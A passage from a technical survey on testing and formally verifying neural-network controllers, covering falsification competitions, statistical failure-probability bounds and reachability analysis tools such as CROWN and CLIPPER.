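Now divide each coordinate's range into ten equal intervals and simulate every combination of their midpoints. No input is then more than 0.05 away from a tested one. If every test scores at least 0.05, the robustness anywhere is at least 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, so no run violates the specification. This covers the infinitely many runs that nobody simulated. The drawback is the number of tests:

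| Number of inputs | Runs needed | Time at 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 10^10 | 116 days |
| 12 | 10^12 | 32 years |

The grid needs about (L/(2m))^d runs, where L is the Lipschitz constant, m is the lowest score and d is the number of inputs. With 12 inputs, halving m to 0.025 multiplies the number of runs by 2^12, or 4,096. An adaptive grid can need fewer runs, because a test that scores 0.5 rules out failures in a region ten times as wide as a test that scores 0.05. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

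A constant of 1 is also optimistic for a closed loop. If each step can double the difference between two states, six steps can multiply it by 64. With L = 64, the grid needs 640 points per input. That is a feasible number of runs for two inputs (about 410,000) but not for ten (more than 10^28).

Tests cannot establish the Lipschitz constant L. The steepest change between any two tested inputs shows only that L is at least that large, because changes between those inputs could be far steeper. The verification procedure in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) therefore either takes a Lipschitz constant for the policy as given or computes one from the network. Hashemi et al. (2023) compute one for the whole closed loop and base a verification method for neural controllers on it. Sampling can provide a formal guarantee when combined with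 a proven Lipschitz constant, but proving the constant requires analysing the network and the dynamics. Akinwande and colleagues' statement that sampling cannot provide formal guarantees is therefore correct only for sampling alone.

### Why a verifier needs more time than a search

Access to the weights removes the first obstacle, but the amount of computation remains an obstacle. Verifying even a single network outside a control loop is NP-complete. A short proof of hardness turns a logic puzzle into the question of whether a ReLU network can violate a linear condition on its output.

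The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Is there an assignment that makes every clause true? Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true, and let its output y be the sum of two kinds of terms:

- For each clause, a penalty. For the clause above it is ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
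- For each variable, x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

No term can be negative, so the output is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Proving that y > 0 for all inputs means proving that the puzzle has no solution, and any counterexample is a solution to the puzzle. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

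This describes the worst case, and many networks that people want to verify are easier. Closed loops, however, can be harder. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that for many practical systems the verification problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case, however long it runs.

Falsification is no easier than verification if the search must find every failure, because finding nothing would then prove that the policy has no failures. Practical falsifiers scale to large policies because they can stop at any time without a verdict.

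### The 2026 falsification competition

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a yearly competition between falsification tools. Eight tools took part, each with ten trials per requirement of at most 1,500 simulations each. The organisers added uniform random sampling for comparison. The teams ran the tools on their own machines and submitted the inputs that caused failures.

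The organisers reran those inputs to check them, but even this simple check could reject a valid input. One model, for example, accepts only throttle angles below 61.2 degrees. A tool found failures just under the limit, the file format rounded the angles up to exactly 61.2, and the checking program rejected them as invalid. The organisers have no comparable way to check a search that finds no failure, because it gives them no failing input to rerun.

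Only two of the models have learned controllers. In one, a neural network keeps a magnet floating at a chosen height. In the other, a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, controls a steam condenser. The rest include a car's automatic transmission, a fuel controller, a line of cars following each other, an F-16's ground-avoidance system and a pacemaker. Five synthetic models are also recurrent networks, but each represents the whole system rather than a controller.

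One requirement for the transmission, AT1, is that the car's speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The tool controls the throttle and brake, and in the constrained version of the task it can change them only every five seconds.

| Tool | How it searches | Trials with a failure | Mean simulations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | At random | 0 of 10 | – |
| ARIsTEO | On a learned surrogate | 0 of 10 | – |
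| ATheNA | Simulated annealing with hand-written hints | 0 of 10 | – |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 5 of 10 | 1,131.7 |
| ForeSee | Tree search over the parts of the formula | 8 of 10 | 472.6 |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 of 10 | 30.7 |
| GLLMPro | A language model proposes inputs | 10 of 10 | 1 |

The first three rows represent up to 45,000 simulations without a failure. Yet GLLMPro, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5, found a failure on the first simulation of every trial. Its prompt includes the requirement and the original signal names, and knowing what a throttle does is enough to guess how to make a car exceed a speed limit.

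The failure is still easy to miss. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, who built a similar tool, work through a version of AT1 with smoothly varying inputs. With full throttle and no braking throughout, the car reaches 120.2 at second 20. If the throttle eases off after about second 17, the car reaches only 119.6. In the constrained version, eight numbers matter, four for the throttle and four for the brake. A failure probably requires all eight to be near one end of their range, which rarely happens under uniform sampling. ATheNA's failure to find it is harder to excuse, because its hand-written hints for AT1 reward a high throttle and a low brake.

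Language models are not the best choice for every system, though. With a limit of 100 simulations, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tool found a failure of the magnet controller in only one of ten trials. Uniform sampling found one in all ten, after an average of 38.6 simulations. The word "throttle" is a strong clue about AT1, while the name of the magnet's only input, a reference position, provides little information. The model's training data may also have included discussions of AT1, since the transmission benchmark has been public for about a decade.

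Small changes to a requirement can also change which tools succeed. In the constrained version of the magnet task, ForeSee, GLLMPro and Ψ-TaLiRo all found failures in ten trials out of ten. With a slightly larger permitted error, GLLMPro still succeeded in all ten, ForeSee in five and Ψ-TaLiRo in none. Someone who had run only Ψ-TaLiRo might have concluded that the larger tolerance had fixed the problem. (Ψ-TaLiRo was at some disadvantage, because it shared one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model.)

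The steam condenser is the clearest example of why finding no failure does not guarantee safety. Its pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35, while the steam flow varies between 3.99 and 4.01. No tool with a reported result in 2026 found a failure, so someone who read only that year's table might think the controller is safe.

*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) records that a tool called FReaK made a steam condenser fail in all ten trials when the steam flow could vary freely, after 45.1 simulations on average. FReaK did not enter the 2026 competition, so that year's results did not include this known failure.

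Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, introduced the steam condenser as a test case. They ran 50 searches with uniform sampling and 50 with simulated annealing, each with 600 simulations, and found no failure. They then added a local search that uses linear approximations of the closed loop to work out how to change the steam flow at each moment. Both methods then found failures in all 50 of their searches, in fewer than 90 simulations on average.

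These failures are tiny, with an average robustness of about −0.002 in a pressure band 0.5 wide, and an engineer might decide to tolerate them. But the local search on its own, starting from a constant flow, had stopped at a robustness of 0.0003 without finding a failure. A very low positive score is a reason to keep looking, though it doesn't establish whether a failure exists.

Neither year's report contains a failure for the constrained version of the condenser task or for SB2, one of the synthetic models. Each may have failures that nobody has found, or it may have none.

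### Coverage of the network's activations

Software testers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests have run. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks by measuring the share of units that at least one test has activated. A tester might argue that if the tests have exercised every part of the network, no part can contain an undetected failure.

The bump shows that tests can achieve full coverage without testing the policy inside the gap. Its three units are all off when the robot is short of the gap and all on when the robot is past it. Any run that reaches the goal has commands on both sides of the gap, so ordinary tests switch each unit both on and off, which is all that full coverage requires.

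Full coverage can also take very few tests. Consider a layer of 500 ReLU units with four inputs and no constant terms. Reversing the sign of every number in an input switches on every unit that was off. Testing an input and its reverse therefore covers all 500 units, except in the rare case where the input lies exactly on a unit's boundary. But the layer can divide the input space into as many as 41 million regions, each with its own combination of units switched on, and the two tests fall in only two of them.

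A stricter measure would count these combinations instead of single units. It would catch the bump, because inside the gap the bump's first unit is on while its third is off, and no test has produced that combination. But the tester would have to cover millions or billions of regions for a single step of the loop, and one test in each would not be enough, because the command varies linearly with the state within a region. It can be harmless at the tested state and dangerous at the far edge.

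A checker could close that gap by deriving each region's linear rule from the weights and computing the worst command the rule allows anywhere in the region. This gives a guarantee about the commands, but the guarantee comes entirely from analysing the network, not from the test runs. Coverage has a more modest use as a guide to testing, since testers can next target a unit or combination that no test has switched on.

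## Bounding the probability of failure from samples

By running a policy repeatedly, a tester can bound how often it fails without a Lipschitz constant or access to the network. This bound is weaker than a proof that the policy never fails.

### When every run succeeds

Recall that n independent runs, each with failure probability p, all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, 300 runs in a row succeed only 0.2% of the time, and if p is 1%, 4.9% of the time. A tester who sees 300 clean runs can therefore rule out any p above about 1%, with at most a 5% risk of being wrong. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the general bound:

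p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on p, 95% confidence | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 20 minutes |
| 300 | 0.99% | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 17 hours |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 5.7 years |

The 95% means that if p is above the bound, testing produces that many clean runs at most 5% of the time. The probability that p lies below the bound also depends on what one believed about p before testing, so it is not necessarily 95%.

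A thousand clean runs of the wheeled robot give a bound of 0.30% on the probability of failure. The 1 cm patch from which the retrained robot always clips its limit covers 0.0625% of the starting square, so the bound is correct despite the flaw. Lowering the bound below 0.0625% would take 4,792 clean runs, and a policy with the patch would complete that many in a row only 5% of the time.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network, the length of a run or the number of inputs. A grid over 12 inputs needed 10^12 runs to support a proof, while 300 random runs support the 1% claim whether there are 12 inputs or 12,000. The formula also applies when robustness doesn't vary smoothly or the policy acts partly at random.

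### When some runs fail

If k of n runs fail, the standard confidence interval for the failure probability p is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower limit is the value of p at which k or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value at which k or fewer failures would have that probability. The two tails add up to the allowed 5% risk that the interval misses the true p.

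For 3 failures in 300 runs, an observed rate of 1%, the interval runs from 0.21% to 2.89%, so the true rate could be almost three times the observed rate. At the upper limit, 300 runs would produce between eight and nine failures on average, and three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

### Runs that do not fit the formulas

Both formulas assume that each run is drawn independently from the distribution that the claim is about. An optimiser violates this assumption because it uses earlier results to choose the next input.

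Guided search can bias the estimate in either direction. In Kanwal and colleagues' tests of GR00T-N1.6, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure probability is about 33% to 38% for random scenes, but 63% to 67% for scenes chosen by guided search. A search can also make a policy look too safe if it concentrates its tests around a local minimum that contains no failures.

The difference also matters when no run fails. On the transmission requirement AT1, neither uniform sampling nor ATheNA's guided search found a failure in as many as 15,000 simulations each. The uniform sampling result implies, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.02% of the allowed inputs cause a failure, while the ATheNA result implies no bound.

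Runs can be dependent even when nobody chose them by their results. Suppose a tester makes 300 runs over ten days, and whether the policy fails depends only on the light in the room that day. The tester then has ten independent observations, not 300, and ten days without a failure bound the probability of failure at 26% instead of 1%. The steps within a run are also dependent, because each state in a closed loop depends on the one before. A run of 500 commands therefore counts as one observation.

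### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

A test that requires 300 clean runs can easily reject a good policy. A policy that fails once in a thousand runs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the 300. Often the goal is only to decide whether p is below some threshold. Corso and colleagues note that hypothesis tests of this kind belong to a field called statistical model checking.

Many of its methods are sequential: the tester uses the results so far to decide when to stop. In the classic version, by the statistician Abraham Wald, the tester chooses an acceptable failure probability, say 0.1%, and an unacceptable one, say 1%. The tester then tracks a number L, which starts at 1 and is how many times more likely the results so far would be under the unacceptable probability than under the acceptable one.

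- A clean run multiplies L by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991.
- A failure multiplies L by 0.01/0.001, which is 10.
- The tester accepts the policy when L falls to 1/19 and rejects it when L reaches 19. These limits keep both kinds of error at roughly 5%.

A policy with no failures passes after 326 runs. One failure adds about 254 successful runs to the number needed to pass. Two failures within the first 185 runs lead to rejection, so a policy that fails one run in ten is usually rejected after about 20 runs. If the true probability of failure lies between 0.1% and 1%, the test may accept or reject the policy and can take longer.

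A tester cannot get the same saving by recomputing a Clopper–Pearson interval after every run and stopping when the interval looks good. Each check gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck, and the 95% confidence level applies only when the number of runs is fixed in advance. Sequential tests account for the repeated checks, but they still need independent runs with the same p.

### Making rare failures common

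For very small probabilities, ordinary sampling spends nearly all its runs on successes. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which failures are more common, and corrects for this afterwards. If the real distribution is p(x), each failure at input x counts p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) · sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failed runs

Suppose a falsification tool has found a failure inside the wheeled robot's patch. The tester draws half the starts from a 4 cm square around that point, which contains the whole patch, and the other half from the full 40 cm square. The chance of landing in the patch rises from 0.0625% to 3.2% per run, so each failure is given a weight of 1/50.5 to correct for the oversampling. A thousand runs produce about 32 failures and an estimate whose standard error is 18% of its value. Ordinary sampling would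 need about 52,000 runs to be as accurate.

This is also a legitimate way to use an optimiser's results. The tester uses them to choose where to sample, then draws new runs from a known q.

A poor q can make the estimate worse than ordinary sampling. Suppose the tester takes 99% of the starts from the small square, but the policy also fails in a second patch of the same size elsewhere. A thousand runs have only a 0.6% chance of hitting the second patch. The estimate will almost always be near 0.0625%, half the true value, and the tester will not be able to detect the error from the scatter of the results. Corso and colleagues recommend checking for very large weights, or combining the estimate with one from ordinary sampling.

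Usually nobody knows where the failures are, so the method has to find a good q while sampling. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of inputs, refits q to the 1% to 20% with the lowest robustness, and repeats this until the batch contains enough failures. Multilevel splitting instead divides the problem into stages, so a probability of one in a million might become six stages of one in ten. It first estimates how often robustness falls below a mild threshold, then how often it falls below a stricter one among those runs, and continues until the threshold is failure itself. The estimated failure probability is the product of the six fractions.

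*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, by Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, replaces the hard thresholds with a penalty that grows with a run's safety margin. Raising the penalty step by step moves the sampled inputs towards failure. At each step, the method estimates the ratio between the old and new distributions from samples of both, using a "bridge" distribution that overlaps with each. The product of these ratios, corrected by the results of the last step, gives the failure probability. The method also uses the gradient of the safety margin to guide its sampling, and trains a neural network to reshape the distributions so that they overlap more.

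One experiment with neural bridge sampling compares two learned drivers that steer a simulated racing car from images. Their average scores are almost the same, 903 and 899, but the first scores catastrophically low on about one track in 40,000, and the second on about one in 105,000. With a budget of at most 100,000 simulator queries, neural bridge sampling could distinguish the two drivers, but ordinary sampling could not.

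Another experiment tests a neural controller that drives a small car up a hill. Other researchers had proved that the controller reaches its target score from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting velocity and found that 1.6 runs in 100,000 then missed the target score. The proof is still valid because it only covers cars that start at rest. The set of starting conditions that led to failure had such an irregular shape that multilevel splitting was less accurate than ordinary sampling. Neural bridge sampling was more accurate than either.

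All these methods assume that someone knows the real distribution of conditions. Ordinary sampling only requires draws from it, but computing the weights also requires its density. Sinha and colleagues warn that a wrong distribution can lead to overconfidence. Their error guarantee also assumes many samples and random walks long enough to explore the whole space. A finite run can miss an isolated group of failures completely, so its result is an estimate, not a strict upper bound.

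### Predicting the next run

Conformal prediction instead predicts how the next run will turn out. A tester records the robustness of 99 runs and sorts the values. If the next run comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the fifth-lowest recorded value is therefore at most 5%. If that value is positive, the next run satisfies the specification with at least 95% probability.

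The same idea gives a statistical counterpart of the reachable set, a region that the robot will probably stay in. The tester predicts the path of each run with a model and records the largest distance between the predicted and actual paths. A tube around the next predicted path, with a radius equal to the 95th-smallest of the 99 distances, contains the whole next run with a probability of at least 95%. The guarantee covers the whole run because each recorded distance is the largest in its run. Six separate 95% regions, one for each second, would guarantee only a 70% probability that the robot stays within all six.

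If all 99 runs succeed, conformal prediction gives the next run at least a 99% chance of success. For the same runs, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure probability, at 95% confidence. These results are compatible because the 99% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the tester might have drawn, while the 3% is a bound for this policy.

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the runs would be just as probable in any other order. Independent runs from one distribution are exchangeable. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, point out that data from feedback control often violate the assumption. The states along a run are not exchangeable, because the robot starts in one place and ends in another. Using the tube can also break the assumption, because a robot that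 changes course whenever the tube touches an obstacle follows paths that the 99 recorded runs do not represent. Adaptive versions of the method tolerate such changes but guarantee coverage only on average over a long period.

### Part-X

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm designed to produce a bound from the search for failures itself, without a second round of runs. The algorithm divides the input space into boxes and estimates what share of the space violates the specification. With the settings used in the falsification competition, it handles each box as follows.

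1. Simulate 20 inputs spread over the box, and 20 more that Bayesian optimisation picks for their low robustness.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results, and use it to estimate the lowest and highest plausible robustness in the box.
3. If even the highest value is negative, label the box violating. If even the lowest is positive, label it satisfying.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in half along a random dimension and repeat with both halves.

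The algorithm also runs some simulations in boxes it has already labeled, and withdraws a label if the new results contradict it. It stops after 2,000 simulations.

Part-X can use runs that an optimiser chose because the Gaussian process predicts robustness everywhere in a box, including where nobody sampled. This replaces the assumption that runs are independent with an assumption about the model. Pedrielli and colleagues require only that robustness is locally continuous, and their guarantee of minimum error holds in the limit of many simulations. With a limited budget, a label can be wrong if the Gaussian process fits badly. The journal version, *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues, 2023), describes the results as formal performance guarantees and leaves partly random systems to future work.

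Khandait and colleagues report 95% intervals from Part-X for the share of inputs that fail, unchanged from the 2025 competition, but do not analyse them in depth. The competition's uniform sampling results can be used to check these intervals, because the number of failures divided by the number of simulations is an independent estimate of the same share. The table shows this check for five requirements in the constrained version, where every tool searches the same inputs.

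| Requirement | Part-X trials with a failure | Part-X interval for the failing share | Share according to uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.056% | at most 0.02% |
| AT52 (second gear) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | about 1.3% |
| AT6a (engine and speed) | 10 of 10 | 5.8% to 19.4% | about 0.6% |
| CCx (gaps between cars) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | about 0.07% |
| CC4 (gap to the last car) | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | at most 0.02% |

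CCx requires the gaps in a line of five cars to stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds. Part-X found a violation of this requirement in every trial, yet its reported interval for the probability of failure is 0 to 0. Rounding does not explain this, since the same table includes values as small as 0.0027%. The interval for AT52 is also 0 to 0, although about one random input in 74 causes a failure. The interval for AT6a is instead too high, with a lower limit about nine times the failure rate that uniform sampling suggests.

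The zeros may arise because the 2021 version of Part-X counts only boxes labeled "violating" in the final share. Two thousand simulations, at up to 40 per box, allow only about five rounds of halving, so each box still covers at least 1% or 2% of the space. Failures that make up 0.07% of the space cannot fill such a box, so it never gets the label.

CC4 concerns the gap between the last two cars. ForeSee and CRLFal each made the system violate it in eight of ten trials, with at most 100 simulations per trial. Part-X found no failure and reported 0 to 0, so someone who read only this row would probably conclude that the requirement always holds. Uniform sampling shows that the failing share of the input space is tiny. But with CC4's 40 inputs, a region that fills only 0.013% of the space can still span 80% of every input's range, so a guided search can find it and a driver could enter it by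 chance.

The share of inputs that fail also depends on the input format. In the unconstrained version of the competition, each tool decides how its signals may vary. Part-X tested the same car with two kinds of signals against AT51, a requirement about first gear. With smooth signals, it found no violation and gave a range of 0 to 0 for the failing share. With signals that jump every five seconds, it found a violation in every trial and put the share between 22% and 59%, though uniform sampling suggests about 5%.

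### A statistical certificate for a learned flight controller

Most of these methods test a finished policy. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, published in August 2026, presents Curr-ES, a method that makes the test part of training. The study uses two systems. One is a cart that balances a pole, and the other is a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone whose state consists of twelve numbers.

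Training starts with a small region of states in which a simple linear controller is provably stable under a simplified model. Curr-ES trains a neural policy on scenarios from this region and then tests it on new random ones. It adds any failed scenario to the training set, retrains the policy, and restarts the test from zero, because the old scenarios are no longer a fair sample for the new policy. Once the policy passes, Curr-ES enlarges the region along one axis and repeats the process.

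The certificate guarantees with 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a violation or to a score below a stated minimum. A fixed-size test would need 459 runs without either failure to establish the same bound. The final regions were 6 times the size of the original one for the cart and 224 times for the quadrotor. If these figures are volume ratios, the axes grew by about 57% on average in both cases, because the cart's region has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has twelve. Even in the original regions, four policies trained with standard reinforcement learning failed in 3% to 14% of the cart's scenarios and in 5% to 48% of the quadrotor's.

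The certificate depends heavily on the choice of distribution. It assumes starting states are spread evenly over the region, and in twelve dimensions almost all of an ellipsoid's volume lies near its surface. An inner ellipsoid 68% as wide in every direction contains only 1% of the volume, so a policy could fail from every start inside it and still satisfy the certificate. This is unlikely for the quadrotor, because runs from the outer part have to pass through the middle on their way to a stable hover, but it could happen in a task without such a target.

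Repeated testing also weakens the 99% confidence. A policy that fails too often has up to a 1% chance of passing each test, and Curr-ES may test many policies before it finishes. If 20 bad policies each take the test, the chance that at least one passes can reach 18%. Dividing the permitted 1% error among the 20 tests would solve this, and the number of runs without failure that each test needs would rise only from 459 to 757.

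A failure probability of 1% is also not very low. At that rate, a quadrotor that makes ten flights a day would violate its limits about once every ten days. The certificate covers only simulated flights, so the bound may not hold for the real quadrotor.

### Trials on a physical robot

The same formulas apply to physical trials, and the results don't depend on a simulator's accuracy. But each trial takes a person's time, because someone has to reset the objects and watch the arm. The next table shows what a tester can conclude if a manipulation policy fails in 10% of its trials.

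| Trials | Failures | 95% interval for the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1% to 32% |
| 50 | 5 | 3% to 22% |
| 200 | 20 | 6% to 15% |

A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials might still fail almost one time in three. To show with 95% confidence that a policy succeeds at least 90% of the time, a tester needs 29 trials without a failure, or 46 with one failure. Showing a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 trials without a failure. At two minutes per trial, this takes about ten hours for one task and one version of the policy.

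Keeping the trials independent takes some care here too, because the battery runs down, the gripper wears, and the person who resets the scene may gradually start placing the object where the robot does well. Drawing the object's positions at random before the session prevents the last problem. If the tester is comparing two policies, interleaving their trials in random order spreads the effects of wear over both.

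Comparing the success rates of two policies takes more trials than people might expect. Suppose one policy has a true success rate of 80% and the other 90%. A tester needs about 200 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

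## Proving that no trajectory fails: reachability analysis

Reachability analysis can prove that no run of a policy fails, whereas a sample of runs can only bound how often the policy fails. The analysis computes the reachable set, which contains every state that the closed loop can enter from the initial set under the allowed disturbances. If that set contains no unsafe state, then no run under those conditions fails.

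Tools can rarely compute the reachable set exactly when a neural network is in the loop, so they compute a larger set that contains it. A safety proof based on the larger set is still valid, but that set may include an unsafe state that no trajectory reaches, in which case the tool returns "unknown".

### Moving a whole set forward

Forward reachability analysis works through the time horizon one command at a time:

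1. Enclose the initial set in a shape that the tool can store, such as a box.
2. Bound the commands that the network can output anywhere in that shape.
3. Push the states and the commands through the equations of motion, together with every allowed disturbance, and enclose the result in a new shape.
4. Check whether the new shape overlaps the unsafe set. If it doesn't, go back to step 2 with the new shape.

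Proving that every trajectory reaches a goal requires a different check, in which the whole enclosure must lie inside the goal at some step. This check can fail even if every trajectory reaches the goal, because trajectories may pass through it at different times.

Reachability analysis requires the network's weights and the equations of motion as formulas. A simulator that only computes the next state is not enough. The tool must also have a bounding rule for every type of layer in the network, and the initial set and the disturbances must be bounded. A tool also may not support the way the control loop runs. CORA and JuliaReach, two of the tools in ARCH-COMP 2026, had no built-in support for an aircraft benchmark that switches between nine networks, so their developers wrote special algorithms for it.

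Take a cart on a rail, where x is the cart's position in metres and the target is at 0. In each step the cart moves by half the distance that the policy commands:

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5 u(k)

The policy is a network with two ReLU units:

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

At most one unit is on at a time, and u always equals −x, so the cart halves its distance to the target in every step. From the initial set [−1, 1], the true reachable set is [−0.5, 0.5] after one step and about a millimetre either side of the target after ten. This is obvious to a person, but a tool has to derive it using general rules for ReLU units. Positions more than 1.2 m from the target are defined as unsafe.

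The simplest rules use intervals. Each ReLU unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so u lies between −1 and 1. Adding half of u's interval to x's gives [−1.5, 1.5], which overlaps the unsafe set after one step. If the analysis continues, the interval grows by 50% with each step and extends 58 m on either side of the target after ten steps.

The bound on the network is correct, since the commands do range from −1 to 1. The error arises when the tool adds the two intervals, because they record the range of each quantity but not the correlation between them. The tool therefore allows x = 1 together with u = 1, although the policy outputs −1 at that position.

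A robot also moves between commands, and the tools in ARCH-COMP enclose that motion too. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, for example, use Taylor models, which combine a polynomial that approximates the motion with an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. The wheeled robot came closest to the post between two whole seconds, so a table of seven moments missed that point, but an enclosure of the continuous motion would include it.

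### Bounds that depend on the state

A tool can preserve part of the correlation by storing two straight lines for each quantity instead of two numbers. For any z between −1 and 1,

z/2 ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1/2.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the bend at zero. Using these lines for both units gives bounds on the command that depend on x, and from them bounds on the next position:

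−x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ −x + 0.5

0.5x − 0.25 ≤ x + 0.5u ≤ 0.5x + 0.25

For x between −1 and 1, the next position lies in [−0.75, 0.75], well outside the unsafe set. Each further step shrinks the enclosure by a quarter, so after ten steps it extends 0.056 m either side of zero. Because the first enclosure lies inside the initial set, the same argument applies at every later step, so the cart is safe for any time horizon.

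These bounds are still loose. Suppose the specification also requires the cart to be within 0.1 m of the target by step 5. Every run achieves this by step 4, but the enclosure does not fit inside the goal until step 9, so the verdict on this requirement is "unknown".

CROWN is a widely used method of this kind. It starts at the network's output and substitutes linear bounds layer by layer until it reaches the input. It also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh. For an unstable unit, one whose input can be positive or negative, the lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1. In the example, a slope of 0 gives [−1, 1], the slope of 1/2 used above gives [−0.75, 0.75], and a slope of 1 gives the exact interval, [−0.5, 0.5]. A variant, α-CROWN, chooses the slopes by gradient-based optimisation and would find the exact interval here. In a network with many units, however, even the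 best slopes usually give bounds wider than the true range.

### Sets that turn

The example has only one dimension, so an interval can represent its reachable set exactly. With more dimensions, the shape of the enclosure also matters.

Suppose a drone corrects both its x and y positions with the cart's policy, in a coordinate frame that turns by 45° after each step. The true set is a square that halves in width every step and ends up standing on a corner. An upright box around such a square must be 1.41 times as wide as the square. With the linear bounds above, the box's width grows by a factor of 0.75 × 1.41, or 1.06, every step, while the true set's width halves. This is called the wrapping effect, and it can ruin an analysis even if the bounds on the network are good.

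One remedy is to use a more flexible shape, such as a zonotope, which consists of a centre and a list of directions along which the state can vary. A tool can rotate the zonotope by rotating those directions, without adding any extra states. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can also have curved sides.

Another way to tighten the bounds is symbolic reachability, in which the tool keeps the linear bounds as formulas in terms of the starting state and carries them through several steps instead of drawing a new box after each one. For the turning drone, a fresh box at each step extends 1.125 m either side of the target after two steps. Carrying the formulas through both steps reduces this to 0.75 m, compared with a true value of 0.25 m. The formulas get longer with every step, so tools often use fresh boxes by default and symbolic analysis only where the boxes are too loose.

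### Splitting the problem into cases

If the bounds remain too loose, the tool can divide the set and analyse each part separately. On the half [0, 1] of the cart's initial set, the first ReLU unit outputs x and the second outputs 0. Both are linear there, so the linear bounds are exact, and the next position lies in [0, 0.5]. The other half gives [−0.5, 0], and the union of the two is [−0.5, 0.5], the true reachable set. Plain intervals benefit less from the split, giving [−0.5, 1] and [−1, 0.5], because they still do not capture the correlation between x and u within each half.

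Branch-and-bound automates the proof by working through a list of regions of initial states. The tool bounds the trajectories that start in a region and drops the region if the bounds prove the specification. If it finds a failing run that starts there, it reports the counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the region in two and adds both parts to the list. The proof is complete when the list is empty.

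An unstable unit has two modes, so splitting on it turns one problem into two. Settling 10 units this way can take about a thousand cases, and 20 units about a million. Exponential growth in the worst case is expected because the problem is NP-complete, but good bounds often prove a region safe while many of its units are still unstable. The cart needs only one split because both units switch at x = 0 and no run crosses zero afterwards. In most loops, later steps make other units unstable.

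A tool can split on a unit's mode instead of the state, but it must then use what the mode implies about the state. Suppose the cart's first unit is off, which means x is at most 0. If the tool replaces that unit with 0 but still lets x range over [−1, 1], then with lower slopes of 1/2 its bound on the next position is [−0.75, 1], which is worse than before the split. An extension called β-CROWN adds conditions such as x ≤ 0 to the bounds, each with a multiplier that it optimises along with the slopes.

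Splitting the state avoids this complication, but each dimension that is split multiplies the number of boxes. For a quadrotor in ARCH-COMP 2026, CROWN-Reach divided three of the state's ranges into eight parts each and a fourth into two, which makes 1,024 boxes. The boxes are independent, so a tool can analyse many in parallel.

### Propagation and combinatorial solvers

The methods described so far, called propagation methods, push a set through the loop. Combinatorial methods instead turn the loop into an optimisation problem, usually a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). For each unstable ReLU unit, the program has a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, and linear constraints describe how the unit behaves in each mode. A solver that maximises the cart's next position under these constraints returns exactly 0.5.

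When the equations of motion are nonlinear, a combinatorial tool divides the state space into a grid and bounds each nonlinear term above and below with linear pieces. The solver then handles the network and the motion together, which preserves the correlation between them. In their paper on FABRIC, Akinwande and colleagues write that combinatorial methods are usually more precise than propagation but take much more computation and don't scale to as many dimensions.

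*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that combines the two approaches. It places linear lower and upper bounds on each nonlinear term in the equations of motion, so it can propagate CROWN-style bounds through both the network and the robot's motion over many steps. If the resulting bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits either a unit or the range of a state variable, choosing the split it estimates would tighten them most.

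CLIPPER can also split the state in the middle of a run. In a comparison on two benchmarks, with 96 pieces to analyse, this gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set.

The table gives the time in seconds to prove each specification that holds in the paper's benchmarks, which are discrete-time versions of the ARCH-COMP systems. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify are combinatorial solvers, and CORA uses propagation.

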